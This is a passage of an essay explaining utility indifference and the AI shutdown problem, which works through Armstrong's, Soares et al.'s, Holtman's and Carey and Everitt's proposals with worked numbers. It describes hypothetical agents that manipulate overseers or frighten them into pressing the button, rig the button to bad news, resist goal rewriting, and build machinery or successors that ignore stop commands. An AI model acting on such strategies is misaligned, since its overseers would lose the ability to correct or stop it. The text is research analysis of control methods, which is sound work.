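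Whether v is a fixed function depends on whose probabilities it uses and when they are taken. Armstrong's 2010 report uses the agent's initial probabilities, so each average is a definite number and v gives every world one fixed value. If the agent used its latest probabilities instead, the averages could change, and v would become a series of different functions.

Armstrong proves that the fixed version keeps the agent indifferent until X happens, but the proof assumes that the agent starts with a probability for every possible world and learns only by ruling worlds out. Real agents also revise their probabilities by thinking. Suppose a history contains two worlds in which the AI survives, worth 10 and 4. The AI first considers them equally likely, so the fixed formula values an explosion at 7. After a week of thought and no new observations, the AI concludes that the better world is nine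 times as likely as the other. It now expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 from surviving. An explosion is still worth 7, so the AI has a reason to disarm the explosives.

The designers can either let the AI update the formula, which restores the indifference but changes the function, or keep the function fixed and lose the indifference. They also can't solve the problem by inserting a more accurate estimate of their own. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that these methods must use the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong, because the agent uses it to make its comparisons.

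So a fixed function of the kind Armstrong described exists for an ideal reasoner that has considered every possibility before it starts. For any other agent, designers have to choose between a stable goal and stable indifference, or find a way to compensate the agent for each change of mind. The size of the problem depends on how much the agent's estimates change. An AI that revised its estimate from 7 to 7.01 would gain only a hundredth of a point by disarming the explosives, so even a small drawback would stop it.

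### When one outcome becomes impossible

U(E0) is a conditional expectation, so calculating it requires dividing by the probability that the detonator fails. If surviving is worth 10 and the chance of failure is 1 in 100, this gives 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. If the chance is 1 in a million, it gives 0.00001 / 0.000001, which is also 10. But if the AI becomes certain that the detonator will work, the calculation gives 0 / 0, which is undefined.

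Armstrong warned that this could cause errors in a real program. This is another reason he gave for making X a quantum measurement, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment, so that the AI can never work out the result in advance. The overseers can still make the explosives extremely reliable, as long as some chance of failure remains. However, the rarer failures are, the less evidence the AI has about what would follow one, and the more it has to rely on its own theory of the world.

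The formula in *Corrigibility* is more exposed to this problem, because it compares a press with no press and the agent can influence both. Suppose the agent considers an action that makes a press certain, such as pressing its own button. To evaluate this action, the agent has to calculate the utility it would expect if it took the action and the button was not pressed. That case is impossible, so the formula is undefined for the action its designers most want to discourage. They could assume that every press has a tiny chance of failing, which would bring the formula closer to Armstrong's.

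Holtman's correction avoids the division by using the value that an agent with the old goal could achieve from the state in which somebody has just pressed the button. This value is defined even if the press was certain, because the agent doesn't need to imagine that it never happened.

In 2012, a commenter called HonoreDB pointed out another way certainty can cause trouble. If an AI is sure that it can't affect X, giving X = 1 any constant value leads to the same behaviour as the careful correction. When such an AI rewrites itself, it might therefore replace the correction with a simpler rule, such as a value of zero. If, several versions later, it begins to suspect that it can influence quantum events after all, it will turn the universe into a machine for influencing them, because surviving is worth far more than zero.

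Armstrong replied that this could happen to any utility function. An AI with a false belief might simplify its goal in a way that seems harmless and later turns out not to be, so designers would want it to avoid such simplifications. He is right that the risk is general, but the correction seems unusually easy to lose this way because its purpose is to make one part of the world irrelevant to the AI's decisions.

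### What counts as the shutdown event

Armstrong and O'Rourke define an event by assigning each complete history of the agent's observations and actions a probability that the event happened in that history. The probability is 1 if the agent clearly sees somebody press the button, and might be 0.7 if it was looking the other way and heard a click. The definition is precise, but somebody still has to specify the probabilities.

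Specifying the event is fairly easy when it is a reading on a quantum detector. It is harder when the event is a person telling the AI to stop, which is the case people care about. Thorstad replaces the button with a more general shutdown request, which people may make in other ways, and asks for compliance only in specified circumstances. His version is closer to what people want from an AI, but a designer using Armstrong's method would then have to specify every form a request could take and the circumstances in which it counts. If she leaves out emails, the AI may be indifferent to the button and still have a reason to stop people from emailing it shutdown requests.

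Designers would also like an event that the agent can't manipulate. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if its probability doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour. A quantum measurement meets this standard, but a button press doesn't, because the agent can talk to the person who decides whether to press it.

One method replaces an event that the agent can influence with a hypothetical one that it can't. For example, a robot serving drinks at a concert earns its reward according to whether a visitor would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity. That depends only on the visitor's age, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands.

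The same method would work badly for an off switch. The AI would respond to whether people would have pressed the button if the AI had behaved in some standard way, so actually pressing the button would no longer control it. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method doesn't suit cases where people want actual control over the AI.

### What counts as shutting down

Soares and colleagues assume that the designers already have a shutdown goal, U_S, and call the assumption unrealistic. Their example is an agent halfway through constructing a building when it receives the shutdown signal. If it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, it could endanger people nearby. If it takes down everything it has started, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. If it has to dispose of dangerous materials, it might find a way that satisfies the written instruction but defeats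 the instruction's purpose.

U_S also has to depend on what the agent did before the button was pressed, not only on its final action. Otherwise, an agent that has already built a successor without an off switch might turn off its own computer, as instructed, while the successor carries on with the work. Goldstein and Robinson's suggestion of defining shutdown as a fall in computing power doesn't rule this out, and it also gives the agent no reason to lower the crane's load before shutting down.

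Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* describes a more extreme failure. An agent that wants to be off might first build another machine that takes over all the matter in the universe, to remove even a small risk that someone would turn the agent back on.

A goal that values all outcomes equally would not help, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer switching off to anything else and so leaves its behaviour undefined. The agent's internal systems might continue with whatever they were doing, which could be organised and harmful. The goal therefore has to specify harmless behaviour. A commenter on the article suggested the goal of making it more than 99.999 per cent likely that the agent runs a routine that cuts its power, but then noticed that the agent might copy itself to get round this.

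Arbital also requires that the goal work in an agent intelligent enough to make paperclips if given that goal instead, because a rock shuts down safely under any goal. Ideally, the agent would also safely abandon its earlier plans and save itself to disk with its records intact, but Arbital expects this to be even harder to specify.

The correction term does not repair a badly written U_S. Suppose U_S gives 5 points for switching off, but by mistake gives 6 if the agent first builds guards to prevent anyone from restarting it. If carrying on is worth 100, the correction is 94 instead of 95. After the button is pressed, building the guards is worth 6 + 94 = 100, and simply switching off is worth 5 + 94 = 99. The agent is therefore indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but if it is pressed, the agent builds the guards before switching off.

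Armstrong's detonator doesn't require the AI to have a shutdown goal, because the explosives destroy the AI however it interprets "shutdown". But if the AI is operating a crane, the explosives can't lower the load, and they don't destroy a copy of the AI in another building.

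## Acting as though the shutdown will not happen

Suppose the designers have settled all these definitions and the AI maximises Armstrong's corrected utility, v. A short calculation shows how it behaves before the shutdown event. Let p be the AI's probability that the explosives will go off (X = 1). Within each history, the correction makes an explosion worth as much on average as survival, which is worth U(E0). The AI's expected utility is therefore

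(1 − p) × U(E0) + p × U(E0) = U(E0)

The probability p cancels out, leaving the value the AI would expect from its original goal if the explosives were certain to fail. The AI therefore makes the same choices as an unmodified AI that thinks an explosion is impossible. Soares and colleagues prove the same result for an agent with a shutdown button (Theorems 4 and 5).

The AI can know that the explosives are 99 per cent reliable, and tell anyone who asks, while still acting as if they won't go off. In 2012 Armstrong proposed using this gap between belief and behaviour as a trap, in which X = 1 is nearly certain but the AI acts as if X = 0. Dmytry, the commenter with the chess program, objected that a capable AI would work out why people had set the trap. Armstrong replied that the AI could understand the trap fully and still fall into it, because the designers had changed what it wanted, not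 what it believed. Dmytry still thought this sounded like a false belief, and asked why an AI would write malicious code if people were going to find it and delete it. But if people inspect the code only when X = 1, the prospect of inspection wouldn't deter the AI, because the correction makes it choose as if X = 1 will never happen.

Suppose someone offers the AI a bet in which it gains 1 point if the explosives fail and loses 1,000 points if they go off. By its original utility function, the bet is worth 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −989.99. The indifferent AI accepts anyway. The correction makes up for anything it loses in an explosion, so it counts only the 1 point. Soares and colleagues mention such bad gambles as a remaining fault of Armstrong's version. The loss would matter to an owner who had let the AI bet with her money, even if it didn't matter to an AI about to be destroyed.

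### Editing the AI's beliefs instead

A commenter in 2010 suggested that designers could get the same behaviour by changing the AI's prior, the probabilities it starts with, and leaving its utility function alone. They would give every world with an explosion a probability of zero and scale up the others:

new P(world) = P(world) / P(X = 0) if X = 0 in that world

new P(world) = 0 if X = 1 in that world

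Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 0.6 per cent to surviving with a backup copy, 0.4 per cent to surviving without one, and 99 per cent to an explosion. The edit changes these probabilities to 60, 40 and 0 per cent. The AI's expected utility is again U(E0), so it makes the same choices as before.

Armstrong agreed that the effect was the same, but he didn't want an AI that believed impossible things. A superintelligent AI could work out that people had altered its prior, and why. It might then find a general argument that agents with altered priors are less effective. It would still prefer survival to an explosion, so it might act to change its own prior. Armstrong acknowledged that the method might be perfectly safe anyway.

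His other example was the oracle whose answers pass through a process with a tiny chance of erasing them. After an erasure, an oracle with an edited prior would know that something impossible had happened. He thought this was probably not healthy for an AI.

This seems to me the stronger objection, especially for an agent with a shutdown button. No evidence can convince an agent that the button has been pressed if it gives that event a probability of zero. If it saw somebody press the button, it would have to conclude that its camera was faulty, and it would carry on working. An agent with a corrected utility function would know that somebody had pressed the button, and the correction would by then be a constant that doesn't affect what it does next.

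### Christiano's lottery

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2010 that indifference would lead to absurd plans. He imagined that someone had made him indifferent to dying the next day, and that he could buy a lottery ticket with a 99 per cent chance of losing 1 point and a 1 per cent chance of winning 99. On average, the ticket is worth nothing. But if he also arranges to die when the ticket loses, he survives only if he wins, so surviving is worth 99 points. Because he is indifferent, dying is worth as much as surviving, and the whole plan is worth 99 points.

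Armstrong answered that dying after a loss is worth the same as living after one, so Christiano would gain nothing by killing himself. Christiano agreed that he would have no reason to kill himself once he had lost. But by then he would already have committed himself, perhaps by provoking people who would kill him unless he had the resources to stop them.

He then restated the objection in Armstrong's own terms. In his example, he will learn at midnight whether anyone tried to kill him that day, and if so he will die. He builds a second agent to play a lottery with a draw at 11 pm. If the ticket loses, the agent tries to kill him, and if it wins, the agent sends him the money at 1 am. He shuts his eyes and ears so that he observes nothing before midnight, which seems to put winning and losing in the same group of histories. He has won in most of the worlds where nobody tries to kill him,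 so the correction seems to make death worth as much as winning.

Armstrong replied that his method makes an AI indifferent to one particular quantum event, not to death in general. All the second agent can do is activate the detonator. The detonator's measurement then almost certainly sets off the explosives (X = 1), but has a small chance of failing to (X = 0). The ticket has already lost in both cases, so both are worth −1, and the plan is worth

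0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × (−1) = 0

This is the same as not playing. The winning worlds don't affect the value of an explosion, because nobody activates the detonator in them and the measurement never happens.

Christiano accepted the reply. He said that he had been confused partly by the definition of a group of histories, which referred to what the AI could observe, and that he had not read the text around the formulas carefully. When a reader recalled in 2012 that people had heavily criticised the method, Armstrong named Christiano's objection as one of the two best and noted that Christiano had retracted it.

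### A button the agent can influence

The trick works against the 2015 formula, which replaces the quantum event with a button press. Soares and colleagues showed this with a coin toss. Under the normal goal U_N, heads is worth 10 points and tails nothing. The agent can either watch the coin or build a tiny arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

The agent maximises the expected value of U_N given that nobody presses the button. If it only watches, the absence of a press gives no information about the coin, so this value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the value is 10. The correction then makes shutdown after tails worth 10 as well. With the arm, the agent expects 10 points however the coin lands, so it builds the arm.

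With the arm built, the coin still lands tails half the time, and the agent is then shut down. Yet the agent would give up almost 5 points of U_N to build the arm.

This is consistent with Theorem 4, which implies that the agent will give up nothing merely to change the probability of a press. The agent values the arm in the example because the arm makes the press coincide with tails. It would give up nothing to build an arm that responded to an unrelated coin, even though that arm would make a press just as likely.

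Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used to criticise evidential decision theory. That theory recommends the action that would give you the best news about the world, whereas causal decision theory recommends the action you expect to improve the world most. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* describes the usual complaint that evidential decision theory favours actions that bring good news even when they make the world worse.

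The best outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. If the agent had a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 points and could arrange to be shut down in every other case, it would value the plan at 1,000 points. It would therefore take extreme gambles and arrange for the shutdown button to be pressed whenever the result was disappointing.

The agent has the opposite incentive when good news leads to shutdown. If an arm already presses the button on heads, the agent wants to remove the arm, because with the arm in place, an unpressed button means tails. Likewise, if the programmers would shut the agent down after it received what it considers very good news, the agent would have a reason to alter them so that they no longer reacted this way. An agent that can't reach its own button could commit itself to doing something destructive after every setback, so that its programmers would press the button for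 it.

### The assumption that blocked the trick in 2010

Whether the agent builds its arm depends on whether the formula compares shutdown with what would happen if the signal were blocked, as Armstrong's does, or if the button were not pressed, as Soares and colleagues' does. Suppose the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button. Armstrong's formula makes shutdown worth 0, because the coin would still have landed tails if the signal had failed. Soares and colleagues' formula makes it worth 10, because the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads.

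| Shutdown compared with | Value of shutdown after tails | Build the arm | Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blocked signal (2010) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| No press (2015) | 10 | 10 | 5 |

With Armstrong's definition the two plans tie, so the agent won't build the arm if doing so costs it anything.

The trick failed in 2010 because Armstrong assumed that the agent could not influence X or make it depend on anything else. X happens after the lottery, and its odds are the same whether the ticket has won or lost. The agent can choose when to activate the detonator, but it can't arrange for the detonator to fail only when the ticket has won. This protects the method even when the AI has avoided observing the result and can't tell winning histories from losing ones, because worlds with an explosion and worlds with a failed detonator still contain the same mixture of wins and losses. A button press isn't independent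 in this way, because the agent can decide what will cause one.

Designers could return to comparing shutdown with a blocked signal, but *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (Armstrong, 2017) gives a reason not to. If people pressed the button and nothing happened, they would try again, try to shut the AI down some other way, or panic because something so improbable had happened. An indifferent AI plans for that world, so it would presumably prepare for their next attempt. Designers would rather have it compare a world in which people choose to stop it with one in which they choose not to, but that comparison makes the trick possible again.

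### Fixed weights

Arbital discusses several attempts to keep the button press in the formula without rewarding the trick. One is to give the two goals fixed weights, whatever the real chance of a press:

0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a]

where a is the agent's action. The agent behaves as if the chance of a press were always 25 per cent, so it sees no point in trying to change that chance.

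The agent can still change which events coincide with a button press. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, U_N is 100 if it misses and 0 if it hits, and U_S is 10 for a safe shutdown in either case. If the button has nothing to do with the asteroid, the agent's score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25. But the agent can take control of the button and commit itself to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The button then stays unpressed only when the asteroid misses, so the score rises to 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5.

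The asteroid is as likely to hit as before, but the agent acts as if it had reduced the risk from 99 per cent to 25 per cent. It would likewise buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and act as if it had a 75 per cent chance of winning. Arbital compares the button to an "improbability drive", a device that makes unlikely things happen.

A reader pointed out, in a discussion of equal weights, that using both goals can also make the agent manage the news in both directions. The agent prefers that the button be pressed when the news is bad for U_N and left unpressed when the news is bad for U_S.

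### Stable actions

The weights above are arbitrary, and Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered replacing them with the correct probability of a press. In a simplified version of their rule, the agent looks for an action that would be best if the probability of a press were fixed at q, and that actually leads to a press with probability q. They called such an action stable.

The agent may have no stable action. This happens in the asteroid example if both goals count a hit as equally bad. The agent starts with a 10 per cent chance of a press. Treating this as fixed, it does best by pressing the button only if the asteroid hits, which seems to reduce the risk to 10 per cent. But the asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting, so this plan raises the chance of a press to 99 per cent. Treating that as fixed, the agent does better to press only if the asteroid misses, which seems to reduce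 the risk to 1 per cent. That plan lowers the chance of a press to 1 per cent, and the agent goes back to pressing only after a hit.

If U_N is the only utility function that counts an asteroid hit as bad, a stable action exists, but it is the wrong one. The best plan at any q below 1 is to press the button only if the asteroid hits. This plan leads to a q of 99 per cent, at which it is still the best plan, so the agent would settle on managing the news.

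### Causal conditioning

Soares and colleagues thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, and they left the details to later work. Giving the agent a causal decision theory would not be enough, because building the arm causes the correction term to rise to 10. An agent that cares only about the effects of its actions would therefore still build it. The fault is in the formula, which calculates the value of continuing from only the cases in which nobody presses the button.

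Olah and Taylor's full proposal therefore changes the formula to use the "do" operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for reasoning about interventions. To evaluate do(no press), the agent imagines an outside force holding the button up, even if something would otherwise have pressed it. The coin is then equally likely to land heads or tails whether or not the agent builds the arm, so building it is worth 5, the same as watching. The asteroid still has a 99 per cent chance of hitting, however the agent ties the button to it.

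Arbital suggests that such an agent may also go wrong because it ignores the real connection between the button and everything else. It may therefore give the actual world little or no probability. Suppose people press the button only when the building is on fire, and that a fire has a 1 per cent chance of happening. An agent that imagines the button being pressed independently of any fire will plan its shutdown as though the building were almost certainly safe, even though every real press will come during a fire.

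Wentworth's *a shutdown problem proposal* uses the do operator in an agent made up of subagents. The agent acts as though no mechanism could cause a press, so it has no reason to arrange for setbacks to trigger the button. According to the proposal, this design would probably share the usual failures of causal decision theory in cases like Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has already acted on its forecast of your choice. An overseer might create such a case by simulating the agent before deciding whether to press the button. The proposal suggests having the agent imagine setting both the real button and the button in every simulation.

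*Stop button towards a causal solution* instead proposes a design that credits an AI for being willing to stop if people tried to stop it, even when nobody does. One reader tested this on an AI whose expected score has just fallen below the 1 point it would get for stopping. The AI considers frightening people into pressing the button, but a press doesn't count if the AI's own behaviour made people want to press.

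### Judging by what people would have chosen

Armstrong's 2017 post proposes another counterfactual. In its example, people will decide whether an AI pursues goal u or goal v. The AI considers the choices equally likely, but it could force either one. It also holds a lottery ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the AI can use the money to raise the chosen goal to a value of 1. Otherwise u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. The AI therefore expects a value of 0.1 if people choose u and 0.55 if they choose v, an average of 0.325.

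Without compensation, the AI would force people to choose v. Armstrong considers two forms of compensation, and the same plan works against both. The AI arranges for people to choose u if the ticket wins and v if it loses, so u is worth 1 whenever they choose it. If the compensation makes v worth as much as u, the plan scores 1. If the compensation instead adjusts the AI's rewards as though each choice were still equally likely, the plan scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

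This plan is objectionable because of how it changes the probabilities, not because of the final probabilities and values. If the AI had honestly raised u to 1 and people had, by coincidence, become less likely to choose it, the final numbers could be the same, yet designers would be happy for the AI to take credit for the improvement. A good correction therefore has to depend on how the probabilities changed.

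Under Armstrong's remedy, stratified indifference, the AI judges each possible case by the goal that people would have chosen if the AI had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. That goal is u in half the cases, whether or not the ticket wins, so the AI can't limit them to cases where it wins. Under the manipulative plan, u is still worth 0.1 on average in the cases where it is the goal. In the other half, where the goal is v, the AI spends any winnings on u, so v is worth 0.5 instead of 0.55. The plan scores 0.3, which is less than the 0.325 for leaving people alone.

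Under Armstrong's proposal, the AI no longer responds to what people actually choose. Taylor pointed out that people would probably not shut down an AI that did nothing, so the chance of shutdown after the default action is close to zero. If impatient people would shut down even an idle AI, the AI would try to find out how patient its overseers were, and in some cases it would ignore the shutdown signal itself. Armstrong confirmed that his proposal worked this way. The proposal stops the AI from managing the news, but it also makes the shutdown button much less useful.

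### A rediscovery in London

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post from September 2025, reprints notes on this problem from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where most of those who wrote *Corrigibility* worked. In the notes, an imaginary computer scientist proposes a series of formulas and then has a clever idea, which is not specified. According to the notes, his idea amounts to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. Such an AI would terrify its user into pressing the button after every setback. Because it believes the button can't be pressed, it would reason as if linking setbacks to button presses could prevent the setbacks.

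One reader took this as a challenge and soon thought he had an answer. Another reader suggested comparing it with Armstrong's old papers, and the first found that he had reinvented utility indifference, along with a known change that avoids managing the news. He concluded that the narrow problem of switching between two goals was solved, and wondered why the notes described it as open.

In his example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for each minute he arrives before midnight. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When somebody presses it, a device calculates how long each journey would take from where Bob is and adjusts his pay to make up the difference. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

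The important change is that the calculation accounts for the traffic at the time of the press. If Bob gets stuck in a jam and then has somebody press the button, his pay reflects how long the bridge would have taken in that jam. In the coin example, the same rule would make shutdown after tails worth 0, so the arm would be useless. The rule resembles Holtman's correction for the car factory, which also calculates the value of continuing at the moment of the press.

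The rule has to allow for everything the button press depends on, including things Bob doesn't know. Suppose the bridge is 20 minutes away if the road ahead is clear and 40 if it's blocked, and both are equally likely. Bob can't see the road, so he asks a friend who can to press the button if it's blocked. If the device uses Bob's own estimate of 30 minutes, he has a 20-minute drive when the road is clear and loses only 30 minutes' pay when it's blocked. That averages 25 minutes instead of 30, so he gains £5 on average by making the press depend on the traffic. He gains nothing if the device takes the traffic into account, either directly or by inferring from the friend's press that the road must be blocked.

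The reader allows for this by suggesting that an actuary who knows everything that happened could calculate the pay afterwards. With that arrangement, his claim about the narrow problem seems right. But Bob still walks as though nobody will press the button. He won't take a route close to both the bridge and the cathedral if it takes one extra minute.

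## Whether the agent keeps its own off switch

An agent that plans as though nobody will ever press its shutdown button won't sabotage the button to stay on, and it tries to obey if somebody presses it. But it gains nothing by keeping the button working, or by making sure that the machines and programs it builds can be shut down.

Under the informal definition that Soares and colleagues gave in 2015, a corrigible agent should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least tell its programmers that they have broken. It should also preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down as it rewrites itself or creates new systems. Soares and colleagues set five requirements for the utility function in the button model, but their corrected formula meets only some of them.

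| The utility function must | Does the 2015 formula do this? |
|---|---|
| 1. Make the agent shut down after a press | Yes, by Theorem 3 |
| 2. Give it no reason to prevent a press | Only in part: it may remove a mechanism that shuts it down after good news |
| 3. Give it no reason to cause a press | Only in part: it may arrange a press after bad news |
| 4. Give it reason to build helpers and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands | No |
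| 5. Otherwise make it pursue its normal goal, U_N | Yes, if this means acting like a U_N agent that expects no press |

The failures on the second and third requirements come from managing the news. Soares and colleagues expected the failure on the fourth to be harder to fix.

### Machinery that ignores the stop command

In the paper's example, an agent starting a construction project has to write the software that will control the heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button. Suppose this takes a little extra time, which loses the agent 0.01 points of U_N. If it leaves out the stop command, the machines will carry on after a press, which loses a million points under the shutdown goal U_S.

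| | Machines obey the stop command | Machines ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 100 | 100.01 |
| U_S after a press | 5 | −999,995 |
| Correction (first row minus second) | 95 | 1,000,095.01 |
| Total after a press (U_S plus correction) | 100 | 100.01 |

The correction has two terms. The first adds the value the agent would have expected without a press, which is 0.01 higher if the agent leaves out the stop command. The second subtracts the value the agent expects from U_S, which is 5 with obedient machines and −999,995 with runaway machines. Subtracting a negative number adds to the total, so the second term offsets the million points the agent loses under U_S with runaway machines. The agent still gains the 0.01, and it therefore leaves out the stop command, however likely a press is.

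In general, the agent prefers whichever of two actions is better under U_N, however small the advantage and however much worse that action is under U_S (Theorem 6).

Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent prefers that the machines stop, and it limits the damage as best it can. But it wrote the software earlier, when that damage had no effect on its choices.

An agent that cared only about U_N would leave out the stop command too. So the fifth requirement, read strictly, calls for an omission that the fourth forbids. Soares and colleagues asked how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour, and they didn't think it should do so "at all costs". An agent that did might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

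They also wrote that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, without explaining how. It is hard to see how it could, because Armstrong's paperclip agent neglects its later goal in the same way. It would destroy the wire it will soon need for staples if doing so gained it a fraction of a paperclip today.

### Choosing a successor

An AI that redesigns itself might also drop the correction. Armstrong's 2010 report treats the correction as a filter that turns one utility function into another. Applying the filter a second time changes nothing, because survival and explosion already have the same average value within each history. Overseers can therefore test any new version of the AI by applying the filter to its utility function and checking that nothing changes. If the filter sits in one place in the code and is easy to verify, the AI would find it hard to adopt a function that fails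 the test without its overseers noticing.

Armstrong also thought it evident that an indifferent AI would normally choose an indifferent successor anyway. He didn't explain why, but a small calculation supports him. Suppose continuing is worth 100 points, and a successor without the filter would use up 1 point disabling the explosives. The present AI plans as though the explosives will fail, so it considers that point wasted and values the unfiltered successor at 99 and a filtered one at 100. It would drop the filter only if running the filter used up more than 1 point.

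He added that none of this is automatic. The AI would have a reason to drop the filter if another agent swore to blow up every AI that had one. It could also keep the filter and defeat its purpose, for example by raising the value of defection in worlds where the detonator's measurement never takes place, since the filter doesn't affect those worlds. He sounded more confident by 2012, when he said in the discussion of his trap for AIs that designers could build indifference into a seed AI (one meant to improve itself) and, under broad conditions, be certain that it would last.

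HonoreDB objects that an AI sure it can't influence X might replace the correction with a simpler constant. The calculation above fails in that case. In the calculation, the AI keeps its filter because an unfiltered successor would waste effort on resistance. But if nothing can influence X, a successor that values every explosion at zero wastes no effort either.

Suppose surviving is worth 10 points, an explosion is fixed at zero, and X has a 1 per cent chance of coming out as 0, so the AI expects 0.1 points. The harm comes if a later version begins to suspect that it could raise that chance to 50 per cent. It would give up almost 9.8 of the 10 points to do so, because a 50 per cent chance of the remaining 0.2 is also worth 0.1. HonoreDB concluded that the AI must always suspect that it has some real control over X.

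Armstrong replied that any AI with a false belief runs this kind of risk. He also said that his formula was more robust than a constant in most cases where the AI can alter the constant, but not where somebody rewards the AI for altering it. HonoreDB's condition is still hard to reconcile with using a quantum measurement, because the more certain the AI is that it can't influence X, the less reason it has to keep the filter.

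### What people need in order to stay in control

*Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, defines the shutdown problem in a way that covers failures like the runaway machinery. The agent makes a first decision, a person then either asks it to shut down or doesn't, and the agent makes a second decision. After that, the agent and any subagents it has built either shut down or keep running, and the outcome has some value for the person. The second decision is separate from the shutdown itself, so the definition allows for an agent that decides to obey but can't. Carey and Everitt assign a value of zero to outcomes that are neutral for the person, and count the problem as solved if the expected value for her is at least zero.

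They name three conditions:

- Obedience: if she asks for a shutdown, it happens.
- Vigilance: she asks whenever, on the information she has, shutdown would be better for her than letting the agent go on.
- Caution: on average, a shutdown would leave her no worse off than neutral.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent solves the problem if it secures vigilance, obedience and caution. A vigilant person asks the agent to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an obedient agent stops, so she does at least as well as she would if it always shut down. Caution ensures that always shutting down would be worth at least zero to her. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable, for example by irreversibly taking over a hospital's ventilators, and a vigilant person would then have no reason to ask it to stop.

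The definition still permits some manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while also persuading people to give it more computing power, and a vigilant person would let it continue because she gains on balance.

Under four assumptions, utility indifference satisfies a slightly weaker version of the three conditions, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually occur but perhaps not every request that could occur. When the agent plans as though no request will come, its plan must leave the person vigilant and must also leave the agent some way to obey. A request must always be possible but never certain. Whatever the agent does, shutdown must not be worse than neutral. The construction agent violates the assumption that it keeps some way to obey. The proof therefore assumes that the agent keeps this ability, even though, by Theorem 6, the formula gives it no reason to.

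Vigilance can fail even when the switch works. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a person is equally likely to want the AI on or off. She asks for what she wants unless the AI manipulates her, in which case she may fail to ask for a shutdown she needs. Manipulation raises the AI's reward, so an indifferent AI manipulates her and then does what she asks. When she wants it off and fails to say so, she loses 4 points. Her average result is −¼, which is worse than if she had shut the AI down at the start.

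Causal indifference, Carey and Everitt's name for Taylor's method of imagining that an outside force sets the button, does better at preserving the shutdown machinery. It adds the value of U_N with the button held up to the value of U_S with the button held down. Software that obeys the stop command scores 100 + 5 = 105, and software that ignores it scores 100.01 − 999,995 = −999,894.99, so the agent writes the stop command. Carey and Everitt's proof for this method assumes only one thing about the agent's plans, that an obedient one exists. But like their proof for the other method, it also assumes that indifference leaves the person vigilant, and in the manipulation example the AI makes the same choice under both methods.

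They propose instead that the agent maximise its reward subject to the three conditions as strict constraints. This works by definition, but vigilance and caution both refer to what outcomes are really worth to the person, and they admit that designers who knew this value could simply tell the agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as keeping her informed by having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, and keeping the agent cautious by penalising irreversible effects.

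### A penalty for losing the ability to stop

Holtman tried to give the agent a reason of its own to preserve shutdown. His correction stopped the agent in the car factory from lobbying about the button press that ends petrol production, but also stopped it from preparing for the switch to electric cars. In one simulation, the corrected agent gave up a step's production to build a faster petrol line just before the press, and never used the line. In another, a process would disable electric production at step 10 unless the agent built one car fewer at step 3 to prevent it. The uncorrected agent prevented it, but the corrected agent didn't, so after the press it built electric cars for three steps and then stood idle.

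The corrected agent did protect its new goal from being rewritten. Holtman put the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent could change it, whereas Soares and colleagues had treated it as unchangeable. He then gave the agent an action that would raise the value of a petrol car after the button press from −2 points. If the new value was 0.5, the agent was indifferent, because it would still have built electric cars, worth 1 point each. If the new value was 1 or above, it did not take the action.

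The agent refused because the correction doesn't compensate for this kind of damage. The penalty in Holtman's formula is what a faithful follower of the new goal could earn from the moment of the press, 190 points in the earlier example. An altered successor that went on building petrol cars would earn −380 by the original standard, but the penalty would still be 190, so the agent's total would fall from 500 to −70. But when the electric line breaks down, even a faithful follower earns less, so the penalty falls too and the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore protects its shutdown instructions but neglects the means of carrying them out.

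Holtman added a sixth requirement that the agent maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for shutdown to be at least minimally successful. To enforce it, he subtracted 10,000 points for every step at which an agent following the new goal could earn less than 5 points from then on. The penalty also applies in the imagined future that the agent uses to calculate its bonus, so it doesn't depend on when people press the button and gives the agent no reason to lobby. With this penalty, the agent gave up the car at step 3 and saved the electric line. But it has no reason to save more than the minimum, because an accident that reduced the value of shutdown from 190 points to 6 would not trigger the penalty.

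The penalty also affected which helpers the agent built. The agent could add a second petrol line run by a subagent, and a subagent that obeyed a stop signal cost no more than one that ignored it. The corrected agent had no preference between the two until Holtman added the penalty, which made it choose the obedient one. When he reduced the correction by a tenth instead of adding the penalty, the agent also chose the obedient subagent, but it began to lobby a little for the button to be pressed later.

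Neither change would make the agent put a stop function on a line that built only petrol engines, because the new goal counts finished cars. Holtman still expected an advanced agent to want control over its helpers, since it can't be sure what it will need them for. That seems plausible for helpers the agent may have to redirect, but less so for one whose job the agent never expects to change.

### What Holtman proved

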